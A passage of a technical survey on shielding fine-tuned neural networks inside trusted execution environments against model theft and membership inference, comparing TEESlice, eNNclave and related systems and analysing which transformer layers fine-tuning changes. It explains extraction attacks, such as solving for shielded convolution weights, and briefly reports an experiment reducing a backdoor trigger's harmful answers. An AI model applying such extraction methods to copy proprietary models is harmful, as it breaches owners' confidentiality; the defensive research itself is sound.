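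Zhang and colleagues conclude that a company can't predict how much of its model to shield without running the attack on it, because the amount varies so much between datasets. However, they tested only shielding consecutive layers from one end, random layers and large weights. Sun and colleagues report that TensorShield, which shields tensors scattered through the network, came close to full protection of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where shielding from either end had required hiding the whole model. They also report that it ran 5.85 times faster on average than the leading earlier schemes. If their result holds up under an independent attack, the problem lies partly in how the earlier schemes chose layers and not in partial shielding itself.

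### The middle layers

None of the five systems shields a continuous block of middle layers, so SOTER, which chooses layers at random, comes closest to testing them. Its results vary widely by victim model. On STL-10, it reduced stealing accuracy from 76.55% to 37.60% for AlexNet, but only from 90.03% to 89.46% for VGG16. AlexNet has so few layers that shielding 20% of them means shielding only one or two, and the result may depend on which ones are chosen. These results don't establish that the middle layers are the best ones to shield.

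Middle layers also have a weakness that the benchmark's attack didn't use. If the layers on both sides of a shielded layer are exposed, the attacker can read its inputs and outputs. Li and colleagues point out that if the shielded layer is a single convolution, the attacker can then find its weights by solving linear equations.

In a convolution with 64 input maps and 3 × 3 filters, each filter has 64 × 9 = 576 unknown weights, excluding any constant term. If the filter's output map is 56 by 56, one image gives the attacker 3,136 equations for those 576 unknowns, so a few images should be enough even if many of the equations are redundant. A hidden section of several layers is harder to solve for, but the attacker can still train a replacement to match its outputs.

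To prevent this, the TEE has to mask the data that crosses its boundary. Adding fresh random numbers each time gives stronger protection than shuffling the feature maps, which leaves their values intact. But the TEE must later subtract the effect of those random numbers. Calculating that effect takes about as much computation as running the exposed layer, so it has to be done in advance. Shielding scattered layers requires masking at more places than shielding a single section at one end.

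### Fine-tuning before choosing what to hide

The team argues that the problem arises because companies fine-tune the whole model on private data before deciding which parts to hide. By then, training has changed weights throughout the network, so the exposed part contains private information whichever layers the company hides. The team's solution, TEESlice, keeps private data out of the exposed weights from the start.

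This diagnosis explains why none of the fixed rules worked, but even if every layer contains private information, some of it may be more useful to a thief than the rest. Fine-tuning also updated the first four layers of the VGG16, yet replacing them with public ones lowered the attacker's score by only 0.59 points. The changes that Neyshabur's team measured in fine-tuned networks were larger in layers nearer the output. The benchmark didn't measure how much each layer had changed, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that in most fine-tuned image networks, hiding just a few early layers or just the classifier doesn't stop a thief, because neither holds enough of the model's value.

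### Systems built for other purposes

Not all of these systems were designed to prevent model theft. Serdab was designed to keep users' images private from an untrusted cloud server, which might reconstruct an image from the feature maps of the first few layers. That risk doesn't arise on a customer's own device, where the attacker supplies the images. SOTER was designed to keep the model confidential and to detect tampering with its output, so it is fair to test it against model theft.

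In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. They chose to shield the last layers partly because of the 2014 transfer experiment, reasoning that task-specific layers would reveal more about the training data. In their tests, hiding only the output layer made the attack no more accurate than random guessing and added 3% overhead.

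Zhang's benchmark also tested membership inference, and DarkneTZ did much worse there. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the attacker was right 82.75% of the time with nothing hidden and 81.10% with the last layer hidden. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two teams used different attacks. Mo's attacker relied on the victim's own outputs, activations and gradients, and hiding the output layer removed the most revealing of these. Zhang's attacker first rebuilt the missing layer in a surrogate model, then used the surrogate's confidence scores.

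Late layers were still the right ones to hide against membership inference, but hiding one was not enough. To reduce membership inference to the label-only level, a company had to hide an average of 16.51% of the model's arithmetic when it started from the output, and 68.46% when it started from the input. To prevent model theft, it had to hide 82.13%, starting from the output. A company that hides enough late layers to protect its training data could therefore still expose most of what a thief needs to copy the model.

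## How eNNclave and TEESlice leave only public weights exposed

Zhang and colleagues blamed the failure of earlier shielding systems on fine-tuning, which had put private information into every exposed layer. A company can avoid this by choosing which layers to expose before training and never training them on private data. The exposed part is then a copy of a model that anyone can download. The transfer experiments suggest that this can work, since a network can often use another network's early layers unchanged. However, the company can't adapt the exposed layers to its own task.

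### eNNclave: public early layers, private late layers

Schlögl and Böhme (2020), in *eNNclave*, built the simplest design of this kind, which divides the network at a single point:

1. Take the early layers of a public pretrained network and freeze them.
2. Add new late layers on top, and train only those on the private data.
3. Run the frozen layers in ordinary memory and the new ones in a TEE that returns only the predicted label.

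DarkneTZ also hides late layers, but it exposes layers that the company has fine-tuned. In eNNclave, the attacker can read the TEE's inputs but could already compute them from the public layers, and the TEE outputs only the label.

Schlögl and Böhme had two uses in mind. One was a face-recognition system on company laptops, whose weights could reveal employees' faces to anyone who stole a laptop. The other was a spam filter whose maker wants to keep the model secret from customers, while the customers don't want to send the maker their email.

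Their main test used VGG16 to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene from 5,360 training photographs. The convolutional layers, with about 14 million weights, stayed public, while three fully connected layers with about 5 million weights were private. The public layers came from a network trained on either ImageNet or Places, a large collection of scene photographs. A smaller test used a network trained on book reviews to predict the star ratings of CD reviews.

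| Task and public base | All layers trained | Early layers frozen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, ImageNet | 59.7% | 57.1% | 2.6 points |
| Indoor scenes, Places | 62.9% | 60.1% | 2.8 points |
| CD reviews, book reviews | 48.5% | 47.0% | 1.5 points |

The review test had only 200 test examples, so its loss of 1.5 points is just three reviews.

Classifying one photograph took 0.074 seconds without protection and 1.313 seconds with the private layers in Intel SGX, the TEE on many Intel processors. Starting the TEE took 0.780 seconds of that. If the TEE is already running, classification is about 7 times slower than without protection, instead of about 18 times. The text model was 65 times slower, or about 23 times slower when it processed many emails each time the TEE started.

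Inference slowed sharply as the split moved towards the input, partly because the convolution code for the TEE was not well optimised. Processing a photograph took 12.3 seconds with the last three convolutions also inside the TEE, and 125.3 seconds with the whole network inside.

Schlögl and Böhme did not try to steal their model. Since the exposed layers are already public, stealing it should be as hard as stealing a fully shielded copy of the same model. But a model built this way may be easier to imitate than an ordinary fine-tuned one, because the thief knows its early layers exactly and has to learn only the late ones. Limiting queries to 1% of the training set's size would allow 53 here, fewer than one per class. Without a limit, a thief could have the model label as many photographs as the company used for training.

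### When frozen public layers cost accuracy

Other researchers have reported larger losses from freezing the exposed layers. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) report in *SOTER* that the fastest partially shielded system they compared with their own, apparently eNNclave, lost between 1.1% and 5.5% accuracy. They explain that a company trains its weights on private data for a particular task, so public weights can't fully replace them. Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on their own models and datasets and found an average loss of 34%, so they left eNNclave out of their main benchmark.

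Most of the disagreement probably comes from how much of the network remained trainable. Zhang's team kept only the last layer private, whereas Schlögl and Böhme trained three layers. A single layer can only compute weighted sums of the public features, but several layers can combine them into new features, which helps when the public ones don't quite suit the task.

The type of image may have widened the difference. Schlögl and Böhme used photographs of rooms at VGG16's standard input size, while two of Zhang's four datasets consist of images 32 pixels wide. If the early layers need to adapt to such small images, freezing those layers loses information that later layers cannot recover, as in Lee and colleagues' two-layer example.

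The amount of private data may matter too. The indoor-scene dataset has 80 training photographs per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Ordinary fine-tuning improves a model more when there is more data, so a company that freezes its early layers gives up more. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the amount of data separately.

A public base closer to the task can make up for the accuracy lost by freezing layers. The frozen Places network reached 60.1% on indoor scenes, compared with 59.7% for the ImageNet network with every layer trained, a difference of only about five test photographs. This fits the 2014 finding that transfer works worse between more distant tasks. Though small, the difference suggests that a company should look for a better public model before fine-tuning the exposed layers.

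The company can measure how much accuracy it loses to freezing by training the network once with the early layers frozen and once without, and comparing the results. It doesn't need to simulate an attack. If the frozen version is too inaccurate, the company might be tempted to fine-tune some of the exposed layers as well. Schlögl and Böhme mention this compromise but did not measure how much it would leak. Zhang's attack on the VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100 gives an idea of the worst case, in which the company fine-tunes every layer and hides only the last. Hiding that layer gave only about 9 points of protection.

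### TEESlice: small private parts at many depths

TEESlice, the system that Zhang and colleagues designed in response to their benchmark, also leaves only public weights exposed. Instead of dividing the network once, it adds small private parts, called slices, throughout a public network, called the backbone. The company builds the model as follows:

1. Take a public ResNet-18 as the backbone and leave its weights unchanged.
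2. Add a slice between every pair of backbone layers that are fewer than three layers apart. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into, and a trainable number α scales its output.
3. Train the slices and their α values on the private data, with a penalty for complexity as well as for errors.
4. Remove every slice whose α is below 0.05.
5. Measure the accuracy. If it is within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, save this version and remove the slices with the smallest α. Retrain in either case, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

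If the ordinary model scores 80%, for example, pruning continues as long as the sliced model stays above 79.2%. Step 5 needs no simulated attack, because every weight trained on private data is in the TEE no matter how many slices remain. Choosing the wrong slices to remove would make the model slower or less accurate, but would not expose private weights.

When the model runs, the GPU does the backbone's convolutions, while the TEE runs the slices and the backbone's simpler operations, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Although the backbone is public, the numbers passing through it are not, because they include the slices' results. The TEE therefore hides them with a random mask. If g is a convolution, h its input and r the mask, the TEE sends h + r to the GPU and recovers the result from

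g(h) = g(h + r) − g(r)

Suppose g multiplies by 3, h is 5 and r is 7. The GPU receives 12 and returns 36. The TEE subtracts 21, which it had computed in advance, and gets 15. The real system first rounds h to eight bits and does the addition modulo a large prime, so that the masked value doesn't reveal how large h was.

The TEE also has to check the GPU's answers, because an attacker could send back altered ones to learn about the slices. It does this by multiplying the answer by a random vector s and comparing the result with a value it can compute cheaply. If the layer's weights are W, the correct answer hᵀW satisfies

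(hᵀW)s = hᵀ(Ws)

The TEE computes Ws in advance, so each check takes far less work than repeating the layer's computation.

### What TEESlice protects and what it costs

Averaged over the 12 main victim models, stealing accuracy against TEESlice was 1.23 times the label-only baseline, compared with 3.76 times for the best earlier system. The thief's copy averaged 29.1% accuracy, about 5 points higher than with full shielding, so TEESlice provided about 55 of the 60 points of protection that full shielding offers. Membership inference did no better than random guessing.

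The results for ResNet-18 give the fairest view of the costs, because there the victim and the TEESlice backbone have the same architecture.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, TEESlice | Stealing accuracy, TEESlice | Stealing accuracy, label-only | Arithmetic in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.47% | 93.65% | 31.40% | 19.88% | 3.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.94% | 76.79% | 10.90% | 15.41% | 5.33% |
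| STL-10 | 87.51% | 86.22% | 29.19% | 21.66% | 3.80% |
| UTKFace | 86.97% | 88.24% | 51.95% | 45.41% | 4.58% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative accuracy loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which the larger ResNet-18 backbone easily beat. For ResNet-18 alone, the average loss was about 1.2 points, and the loss exceeded the 1% tolerance on three of the four datasets.

For eight of the 12 victims, the thief got a better copy from the model protected by TEESlice than from the fully shielded one, by as much as 16 points for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. This is possibly because a model built on an unchanged public backbone is easier to imitate. The team also varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. But the main results of that test are for CIFAR-100, where TEESlice had already done better than full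 shielding in the first comparison, so the claim that TEESlice matches full shielding is less certain for the other datasets.

TEESlice ran an average of 4.95% of the arithmetic inside the TEE. A company that hid layers starting from the output end had to run more than ten times as much there to reach the label-only baseline. In the extended version, which has 20 victim models, Li and colleagues report 3.44% of the arithmetic in the TEE and a stealing accuracy of 1.32 times the baseline.

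The speedup was smaller than you would expect from these percentages. On a desktop computer with SGX and a GPU, ResNet-18 processed 7.67 images per second when it ran entirely in the TEE, and 288.56 without protection. TEESlice processed between 46.63 and 65.24, depending on the dataset. This was six to nine times faster than full shielding, but four to six times slower than the unprotected model.

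For VGG16, the paper reports that TEESlice was up to 47 times faster than full shielding. Some of that speedup comes from replacing VGG16 with a ResNet-18 backbone, which without any slices runs about five times faster than VGG16 in a TEE.

Moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 36% of the running time. The slices took 40%, the backbone's simpler operations 21%, and its convolutions on the GPU only 3%. These figures exclude preparing the masks in advance.

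### Why slices can do better than a single split

With a single split, the company has to choose one depth where the public layers end. No single depth suited every task in either the transfer or the fine-tuning experiments. Lee and colleagues found that the first layers most need to adapt for blurred images, so a company using eNNclave for a blurry camera would have to place the split near the input. The TEE would then have to run almost the whole network, including layers that hardly needed to change.

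Slices avoid this because the company can make a small correction near the input without hiding every later layer. The public backbone still does most of the computation at every depth, and each slice adds only what the public layer lacks. Training and pruning determine where the corrections go, so the company doesn't need to know in advance which layers are general for its task.

This works only if small corrections are enough. They often seem to be, since the networks that Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned stayed close to their public starting weights. A task that needs entirely new features would need larger slices, which would remove much of the advantage.

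A single split is still simpler. eNNclave sends data into the TEE only once, and the attacker could compute that data anyway, so it doesn't need the masks that TEESlice needs at every crossing. A company has little reason to use slices if its last few layers can do the task well enough on public features.

### Adapters as the private part of a transformer

Companies that fine-tune large transformers often already keep the private weights separate, because training every weight is expensive. They freeze the public model and train small additions called adapters. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the public model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA computes

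y = Wx + BAx

W is a frozen d × d matrix. A is r × d and B is d × r, where r is much smaller than d. The adapter reduces x to r numbers and then expands them back to d, so it can change the output in at most r independent directions.

W has d² weights and its adapter has 2dr. In the smaller vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested, d is 768 and r is 4, so W has 589,824 weights and the adapter has 6,144, about 1% as many. The team placed adapters on the query and value matrices in each of 12 layers. Together, the 24 adapters have 147,456 weights, a quarter as many as one of those matrices.

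Companies often merge an adapter into the public weights by storing W + BA as one matrix, which makes the model faster. A company that wants to hide its adapters can't do this outside the TEE, because anyone with the public W could subtract it from the merged matrix to get BA.

Li and colleagues adapted TEESlice to transformers by treating each LoRA adapter as a slice. They found α too difficult to train in such large models, so they pruned the adapters with the smallest weights instead, then retrained and checked the accuracy as before.

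Across four vision transformers and three image datasets, the remaining adapters accounted for 0.089% of the model's arithmetic on average, and accuracy fell by a relative 0.235%. The 0.089% doesn't include the time spent moving data, which was a large part of the overhead in the convolutional version.

The paper describes this as protection for large language models, but it tested vision transformers, which classify images, and only one text model, a fairly small transformer called BART. The team tested BART on three tasks with two possible answers each. Stealing accuracy averaged 81.46% with nothing hidden, 56.05% with everything hidden and 55.49% with TEESlice.

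On one of those tasks, judging whether a film review is positive, the thief scored 50.92% against both TEESlice and full shielding, about the same as guessing. The attack apparently learned nothing from the victim's answers, and a better attack might do well against both defenses. None of these tests covers a model that writes text, whose answers give an attacker much more information than a single label does.

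### Masking attention

Transformers create a further problem for the masks. In a convolution, the weights are fixed, so the TEE can compute the mask's effect before any input arrives. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. If q is a query, k a key, and r and s their masks, the GPU computes

(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs

The TEE needs qk but can compute only rs in advance. Computing qs and rk takes at least as much work as computing qk directly, so sending the multiplication to the GPU saves the TEE no computation.

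Li and colleagues replace some of the attention with a simpler version that uses only fixed weights, which the TEE can mask in the usual way. During training, each layer outputs a mixture of the two:

output = β × ordinary attention + (1 − β) × simpler attention

Training penalises large values of β. After training, the company keeps ordinary attention only in the layers where β has stayed high. Replacing ordinary attention in every layer would make the model much less accurate, according to the paper. The company therefore changes the public model, which goes further than adding adapters to it.

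### Shielding only some of the adapters

Even small adapters can slow a model down, because data has to enter and leave the TEE at each one. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this delay by shielding only the adapters that would help a thief most and running the others on the GPU.

To find those adapters, they add random noise during training and use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to rank the adapters by their effect on model theft. They then compress the chosen adapters by removing whole parts, so the TEE stores less and exchanges less data with the GPU.

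The thief's copy reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the TEE held the whole model. AegisGuard ran inference two to three times faster than the best earlier systems and used a quarter as much TEE memory.

AegisGuard lacks TEESlice's main guarantee, though, because the adapters it exposes were trained on private data. Whether they are safe to expose depends on how well the ranking predicts a real attack, as with TensorShield. Hiding every adapter avoids this uncertainty but slows the model.

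### What an attacker can still see

TEESlice's security depends on its masks as much as on which weights it shields, because data crosses the TEE's boundary many times for every input. Li and colleagues note that a random mask gives perfect secrecy only if it is as large as the data and is never reused. Producing enough fresh masks takes a lot of computation, so designers have a reason to produce fewer. Saini and colleagues found weaknesses in partially shielded language models that rely on noise computed in advance. An owner should therefore check how a system produces its masks, even if it exposes only public weights.

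Some systems fine-tune the whole model and disguise the weights they expose, instead of exposing only public weights. This approach is fast and doesn't change how the company trains. Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *LoRO* that their disguised language models took 1.49 times as long to run as unprotected ones, while models run entirely inside a TEE took 112 times as long. They also report no loss of accuracy and no need for retraining.

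eNNclave and TEESlice don't need to disguise the weights they expose, because those weights are already public. They therefore avoid a weakness of light disguises, which can fail because fine-tuned weights remain similar to the public weights they started from, letting an attacker match the two. The attack on ShadowNet's convolutions worked this way. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues found that the lightweight disguises in several systems for language models share a weakness of this kind. They proposed a stronger disguise called ArrowCloak, which *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then broke.

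These designs help only if most of the model is already public. *CoreGuard* (2024) argues that shielding only the adapters works mainly for models built for a particular task. A company that has spent millions of dollars training its own general language model would expose nearly everything of value if it hid only the adapters. It could fine-tune someone else's public model instead, but would lose the advantage it had paid for. If it exposes a disguised version of its own base model, a thief has no public original to match the weights against, unless the company later releases a closely related model.

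## Where fine-tuning changes a transformer and where the change matters

A company that trains only adapters knows where its private weights are. If it instead fine-tunes every weight of a public transformer, it can see which weights changed but not which changes matter. When its TEE can't hold the whole model, it has to decide which layers carry its contribution, and the usual guess is the late ones. The activations (the numbers each layer passes on) of fine-tuned transformers and their public bases do differ most near the output, but this doesn't confirm the guess, because activations can differ a lot at a layer whose weights never changed.

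### Activations differ most near the output

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They fine-tuned a 12-layer version of BERT, a language model from Google, separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), finding the answer to a question in a passage, and working out which word in a sentence each other word depends on (parsing). For each layer, they measured how similar the representations of 5,000 tokens were to one another in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. This measure is closely related to CKA.

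How deep the changes reached depended on the task, even in one small model. Fine-tuning for inference changed the model least, and even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84. The question-answering model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model diverged as early as layers 4 and 5, which is surprising because earlier research found that the original BERT already holds much of the grammatical information a parser needs.

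How much fine-tuning changed the models' behavior also depended on the text, as in Wolfram and Schein's comparison. The fine-tuned models behaved much more like the original BERT on Wikipedia sentences, which resemble its pretraining data, than on text from their own tasks.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, used CKA to compare layers in RoBERTa and ALBERT, two successors of BERT, across 12 language tasks. The layers of a fine-tuned model fell into two groups, roughly the first ten and the last 14, with high similarity within each group and little between them. The early group resembled the pretrained model.

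Newer models show much the same pattern. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest changes were in about the last tenth of the layers, where CKA with the original model fell to roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, used LoRA to make a small Qwen model give harmful medical advice and found its activations diverged mainly in the last three layers.

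Robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, are a more extreme case. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of one such model, OpenVLA, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. One version outputs movements as tokens and the other, OFT, as continuous numbers. The cosine similarity of their average activations was above 0.999 from layer 1 to layer 15, but only 0.917 to 0.938 at the last layer.

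Grant's team also compared four OFT models that had learned different sets of tasks, and these were much more similar to each other at the last layer (0.973 to 0.992). The output format therefore changed the late layers more than the choice of tasks did. If a public model already uses the victim's output format, a thief can get that part of the change from the public model.

### Later layers inherit earlier changes

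Because a transformer has residual connections, a change made by one layer stays in the vector passed to later layers, which can amplify it.

Suppose a model's vector has only two numbers, u and v. Each is 1 or −1, and the test inputs cover all four combinations. Layers 1 and 2 don't change the vector. In the public model, layer 3 adds −v to the second number, which makes it zero. The company's fine-tuning changes one weight, so that layer 3 adds only −0.5v and leaves 0.5v. Layers 4, 5 and 6 are identical in both models, and each doubles the second number by adding it to itself.

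| After layer | Public model | Fine-tuned model | CKA | Did fine-tuning change this layer's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (u, 0 + v) | (u, 0 + v) | 1.00 | No |
| 3 | (u, 0) | (u, 0.5v) | 0.97 | Yes |
| 4 | (u, 0) | (u, v) | 0.71 | No |
| 5 | (u, 0) | (u, 2v) | 0.24 | No |
| 6 | (u, 0) | (u, 4v) | 0.06 | No |

Suppose the company's task is to tell whether v was positive, which the public model can't do because it has erased v. There are three ways to look for the layer responsible:

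- **Change in weights.** Subtracting the public weights from the company's gives zero everywhere except layer 3.
- **Change in activations.** CKA is lowest at layer 6, whose weights are public, and has barely moved at layer 3.
- **Effect of swapping a layer back.** Putting the public layer 6 into the company's model changes nothing. Putting the public layer 3 back removes the company's contribution completely.

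An attacker who replaces a shielded layer with the public model's version makes the same swap. If the company shielded layer 6 because of its low CKA, it would hide nothing of value, and the attacker would have a perfect copy without querying the model.

The change in weights gives the right answer here only because a single weight changed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every layer a little, and the layer-resetting experiments on image networks showed that how far a layer's weights move is a poor guide to whether the change matters.

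ALBERT is a real example of the same problem. All its layers share one set of weights, so fine-tuning must change every layer's weights identically. Phang's team found early and late groups of layers in ALBERT too, even though the late layers' weights can't have changed more than the early ones'.

Differences that appear in earlier layers can also shrink in later ones. Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, fine-tuned models of protein sequences in two ways, by training every weight and by training adapters on a compressed copy. In most of the models, the two versions diverged in the middle or late layers, but in Ankh Base they differed substantially in the early and middle layers and then converged near the output. High similarity at a late layer therefore doesn't prove that earlier layers are alike.

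### Copying activations is different from swapping weights

Besides comparing similarity scores, Ciaperoni's team copied activations from the original model into the harmful medical model at the third-to-last layer as the harmful model wrote each word. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, this increased how often the model recommended urgent care by 11.8 percentage points. Copying activations at the third layer had no significant effect.

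The activations at the third-to-last layer are the product of every layer up to that point, so copying them in replaces the work of all those layers at once, and the harmful change could have been in any of them. Copying in activations at the third layer replaces the work of only three layers, and every later fine-tuned layer still has its effect.

The invented model would give the same pattern. Copying in the public model's vector after layer 5 removes the ability the company added, even though layer 5's weights are public. Copying it in after layer 2 has no effect, because the changed layer 3 still runs afterward. The medical experiment shows that much of the harmful behaviour depended on what the model had computed by the third-to-last layer. The team would have had to swap weights to find out which ones were responsible.

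### Change and importance in four language models

Li and Sen's team investigated whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning also contribute most to the task. They fine-tuned every weight of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, using two datasets for each task.

To measure importance, they ran each fine-tuned model on normal inputs and on corrupted ones. For sentiment, they masked the words that gave away the opinion. For question answering, they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation they masked the whole English sentence. They then scored every connection between two components of the model, such as an attention head and a later feed-forward part:

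score = | average of (slope × change in activation) |

The change in activation is the difference between its values in the normal and corrupted runs. The slope is how fast the model's preference for the correct answer changes as that activation changes. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the activation changes by 2, the product is 1.

The team kept the 400 highest-scoring connections, which were enough to preserve at least 90% of the model's performance. Because the score is only an approximation, they also corrupted those connections directly. Performance fell by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% when they corrupted 400 random connections.

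Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many contributed little or nothing. On a scale from 0 (one layer has all the importance) to 1 (all layers are equally important), the models scored between 0.40 and 0.74. Changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers where attention changed most were often not the important ones, and Li, Sen and colleagues describe the link between change and importance as weak.

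This result is a good reason not to choose which layers to shield by how much their activations changed. It gives weaker support for choosing them by importance, because the public model may contain the same important components.

A further experiment suggests that fine-tuning alters some important components in ways that affect performance. Fine-tuning a model for one task usually made it worse at an unrelated one. Freezing the components important to both tasks and training the rest improved performance on the unrelated task by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that changing the shared components caused some of the damage, but not how much the model needed those changes to learn the task it was fine-tuned for.

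Attention changed much less in Llama-2-7B than in Llama-3.2-1B. The team suggest that larger models already have more reusable features. If so, a company may have less to hide in a large fine-tuned model, relative to the model's size. But the team trained the larger model for fewer passes on most of the datasets, which could account for some of the difference.

### Swapping layers back to their public versions

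In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) took five public models already trained to chat or follow instructions and fine-tuned each one on five datasets. They then restored the public weights of a few neighbouring layers at a time, at every depth, and measured how much the fine-tuned model's error rose.

If the company hides those layers, this swapped model is the surrogate an attacker would have before any training. The experiment resembles theft more closely than comparisons of activations do, but Liu's team were studying fine-tuning and did not retrain the swapped model.

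Mostly the same layers mattered for every dataset. The team ranked each model's layers by the damage from swapping them, and the average correlation between a model's rankings for different datasets ranged from 0.61 to 0.87. The starting model therefore largely determined which layers fine-tuning made hard to replace.

The team could predict the ranking before fine-tuning by using CKA to compare each layer of the public model with its neighbours. Swapping layers back after fine-tuning did more damage where activations changed quickly from one layer to the next. The correlation between similarity and damage was between −0.51 and −0.97, depending on the model and dataset.

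In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the change was fastest between layers 8 and 14 and small after layer 15. A company using the swap test would therefore hide layers in the first half of this model, while a company comparing activations with the public model, as Li and Sen's team did, would hide the last few layers.

The prediction did not hold for the original Llama-2-7B, without chat training, where the correlation was close to zero, ranging from −0.31 to 0.15. A company that fine-tunes a raw pretrained model can't rely on the prediction.

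By contrast, the swaps in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* did little harm in the middle of the network. These two sets of results are not enough for a company to assume that any particular depth matters in its own model.

Liu's team also tested their predictions by training Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they trained only the five layers with the fastest change, the model's error fell almost as quickly over the first 50 steps as when they trained the whole model. Training the five layers with the slowest change worked less well.

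They then tried to stop the same model from learning a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes it give harmful answers. When every layer was trained, the model gave harmful answers in 35.0% of tests. Freezing the five slowest-changing layers reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing the five fastest-changing ones reduced it to 9.0%. The other layers still learned some of the backdoor, so an attacker who can't see the shielded layers might partly compensate by retraining the exposed ones.

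### What a transformer can do without some of its layers

The late layers whose activations change most may also be the easiest to remove. Phang and colleagues found that they could discard the top few layers of their fine-tuned models with little loss in performance. The late layers were so similar that each one added little.

If a company hides only those top few layers, an attacker may be able to drop them, rather than replace them, and train a new classifier on the output of the last exposed layer. This is an inference, and the attacker would need enough answers to train the classifier, but it is a serious problem for a scheme that hides only the end of a transformer.

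How many layers a model needs depends on the task. Merchant's team removed BERT's upper layers before fine-tuning it. With three layers, it came close to the full model on natural language inference, and with five it did so on question answering. Parsing needed more layers, and its accuracy fell fastest as the team removed them. The team point out that the inference result may mean that most of the test examples were easy, rather than that three layers are enough to reason well.

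Similar redundancy appears in robot-control models. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) describes removing layers that have high CKA with their neighbours, then fine-tuning the smaller model. The smaller model remained competitive on three simulated benchmarks and ten real-world tasks.

The damage can be much worse without fine-tuning afterwards. Grant's team set one layer at a time to zero in two robot-control models. In SmolVLA, they zeroed layers in the part that generates movements and averaged the results over those layers.

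| Tasks | SmolVLA intact | SmolVLA with one layer zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Different objects | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Different positions | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Long tasks | 41.2% | 19.2% |

Performance fell most on the long tasks, probably because one mistake can make the later steps fail. A company that tests only short, easy tasks could therefore decide that a layer is dispensable when an ability its customers pay for depends on it. The other model, X-VLA, failed every task whichever layer the team zeroed.

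Deleting layers shows more clearly which ones can be left exposed than which ones should be hidden, because a model that fails without a layer may work again with the public version of that layer.

### Relearning layers from random weights

If a company keeps its base model private, an attacker can't replace the hidden layers with public ones and has to learn them from the model's answers. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (Tamkin, Singh and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence about which layers are hardest to relearn.

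Researchers kept the first few layers of BERT, gave the rest random weights, and then fine-tuned the whole network. They repeated this with the cutoff at every depth, using 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples, for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive or whether a sentence was grammatical. The grammar dataset was too small for the 50,000-example runs.

With plenty of data, BERT's original early layers provided most of the benefit. The researchers suggest that the network could learn substitutes for the middle and late layers but relied more on the originals when data was scarce. An attacker with 500 answers might therefore struggle to replace late layers that an attacker with 50,000 could relearn.

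The most useful layers also differed between tasks. Using 5,000 examples, the team tested blocks of three neighbouring layers by either randomising only that block or keeping only that block. For judging whether a sentence answers a question, nearly all the benefit came from the first four layers. Film reviews depended more on the middle layers, while the benefit for grammar was spread more evenly.

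Early layers can be valuable even if their activations barely predict the answer. When the team trained a simple classifier on the activations of each frozen layer, the classifiers for the first six layers performed close to chance. Yet a model that kept those six layers and had the rest randomised before fine-tuning was much more accurate than one that started with random weights throughout. A company that looked for valuable layers by testing how well each one predicts the answer would have overlooked the first six.

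This experiment is only a rough model of theft. Tamkin's team kept layers from the original BERT, whereas a thief would start with exposed layers that already fit the victim's task, and so would probably need less data. The thief would also train on the victim model's outputs instead of correct labels.

### Choosing where the private change goes

A company that hasn't started fine-tuning can choose which layers will hold its private weights instead of searching for them later. Merchant's team froze BERT's early layers to test how much of the model had to change. Performance on natural language inference barely fell as long as the last two layers could train. Performance on question answering fell when only the last three or fewer could train, and performance on parsing fell with fewer layers frozen.

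With the first ten layers frozen, the inference model would be a transformer version of eNNclave, with ten layers that anyone can download and two private ones in the TEE. Hiding only two layers would be safe because fine-tuning wouldn't change the other ten. The comparison of activations doesn't justify doing the same with the fully fine-tuned model, whose first ten layers also changed.

Adapters can also go in fewer layers. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, score each layer of the public model before fine-tuning:

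importance = 1 − CKA(layer's input, layer's output)

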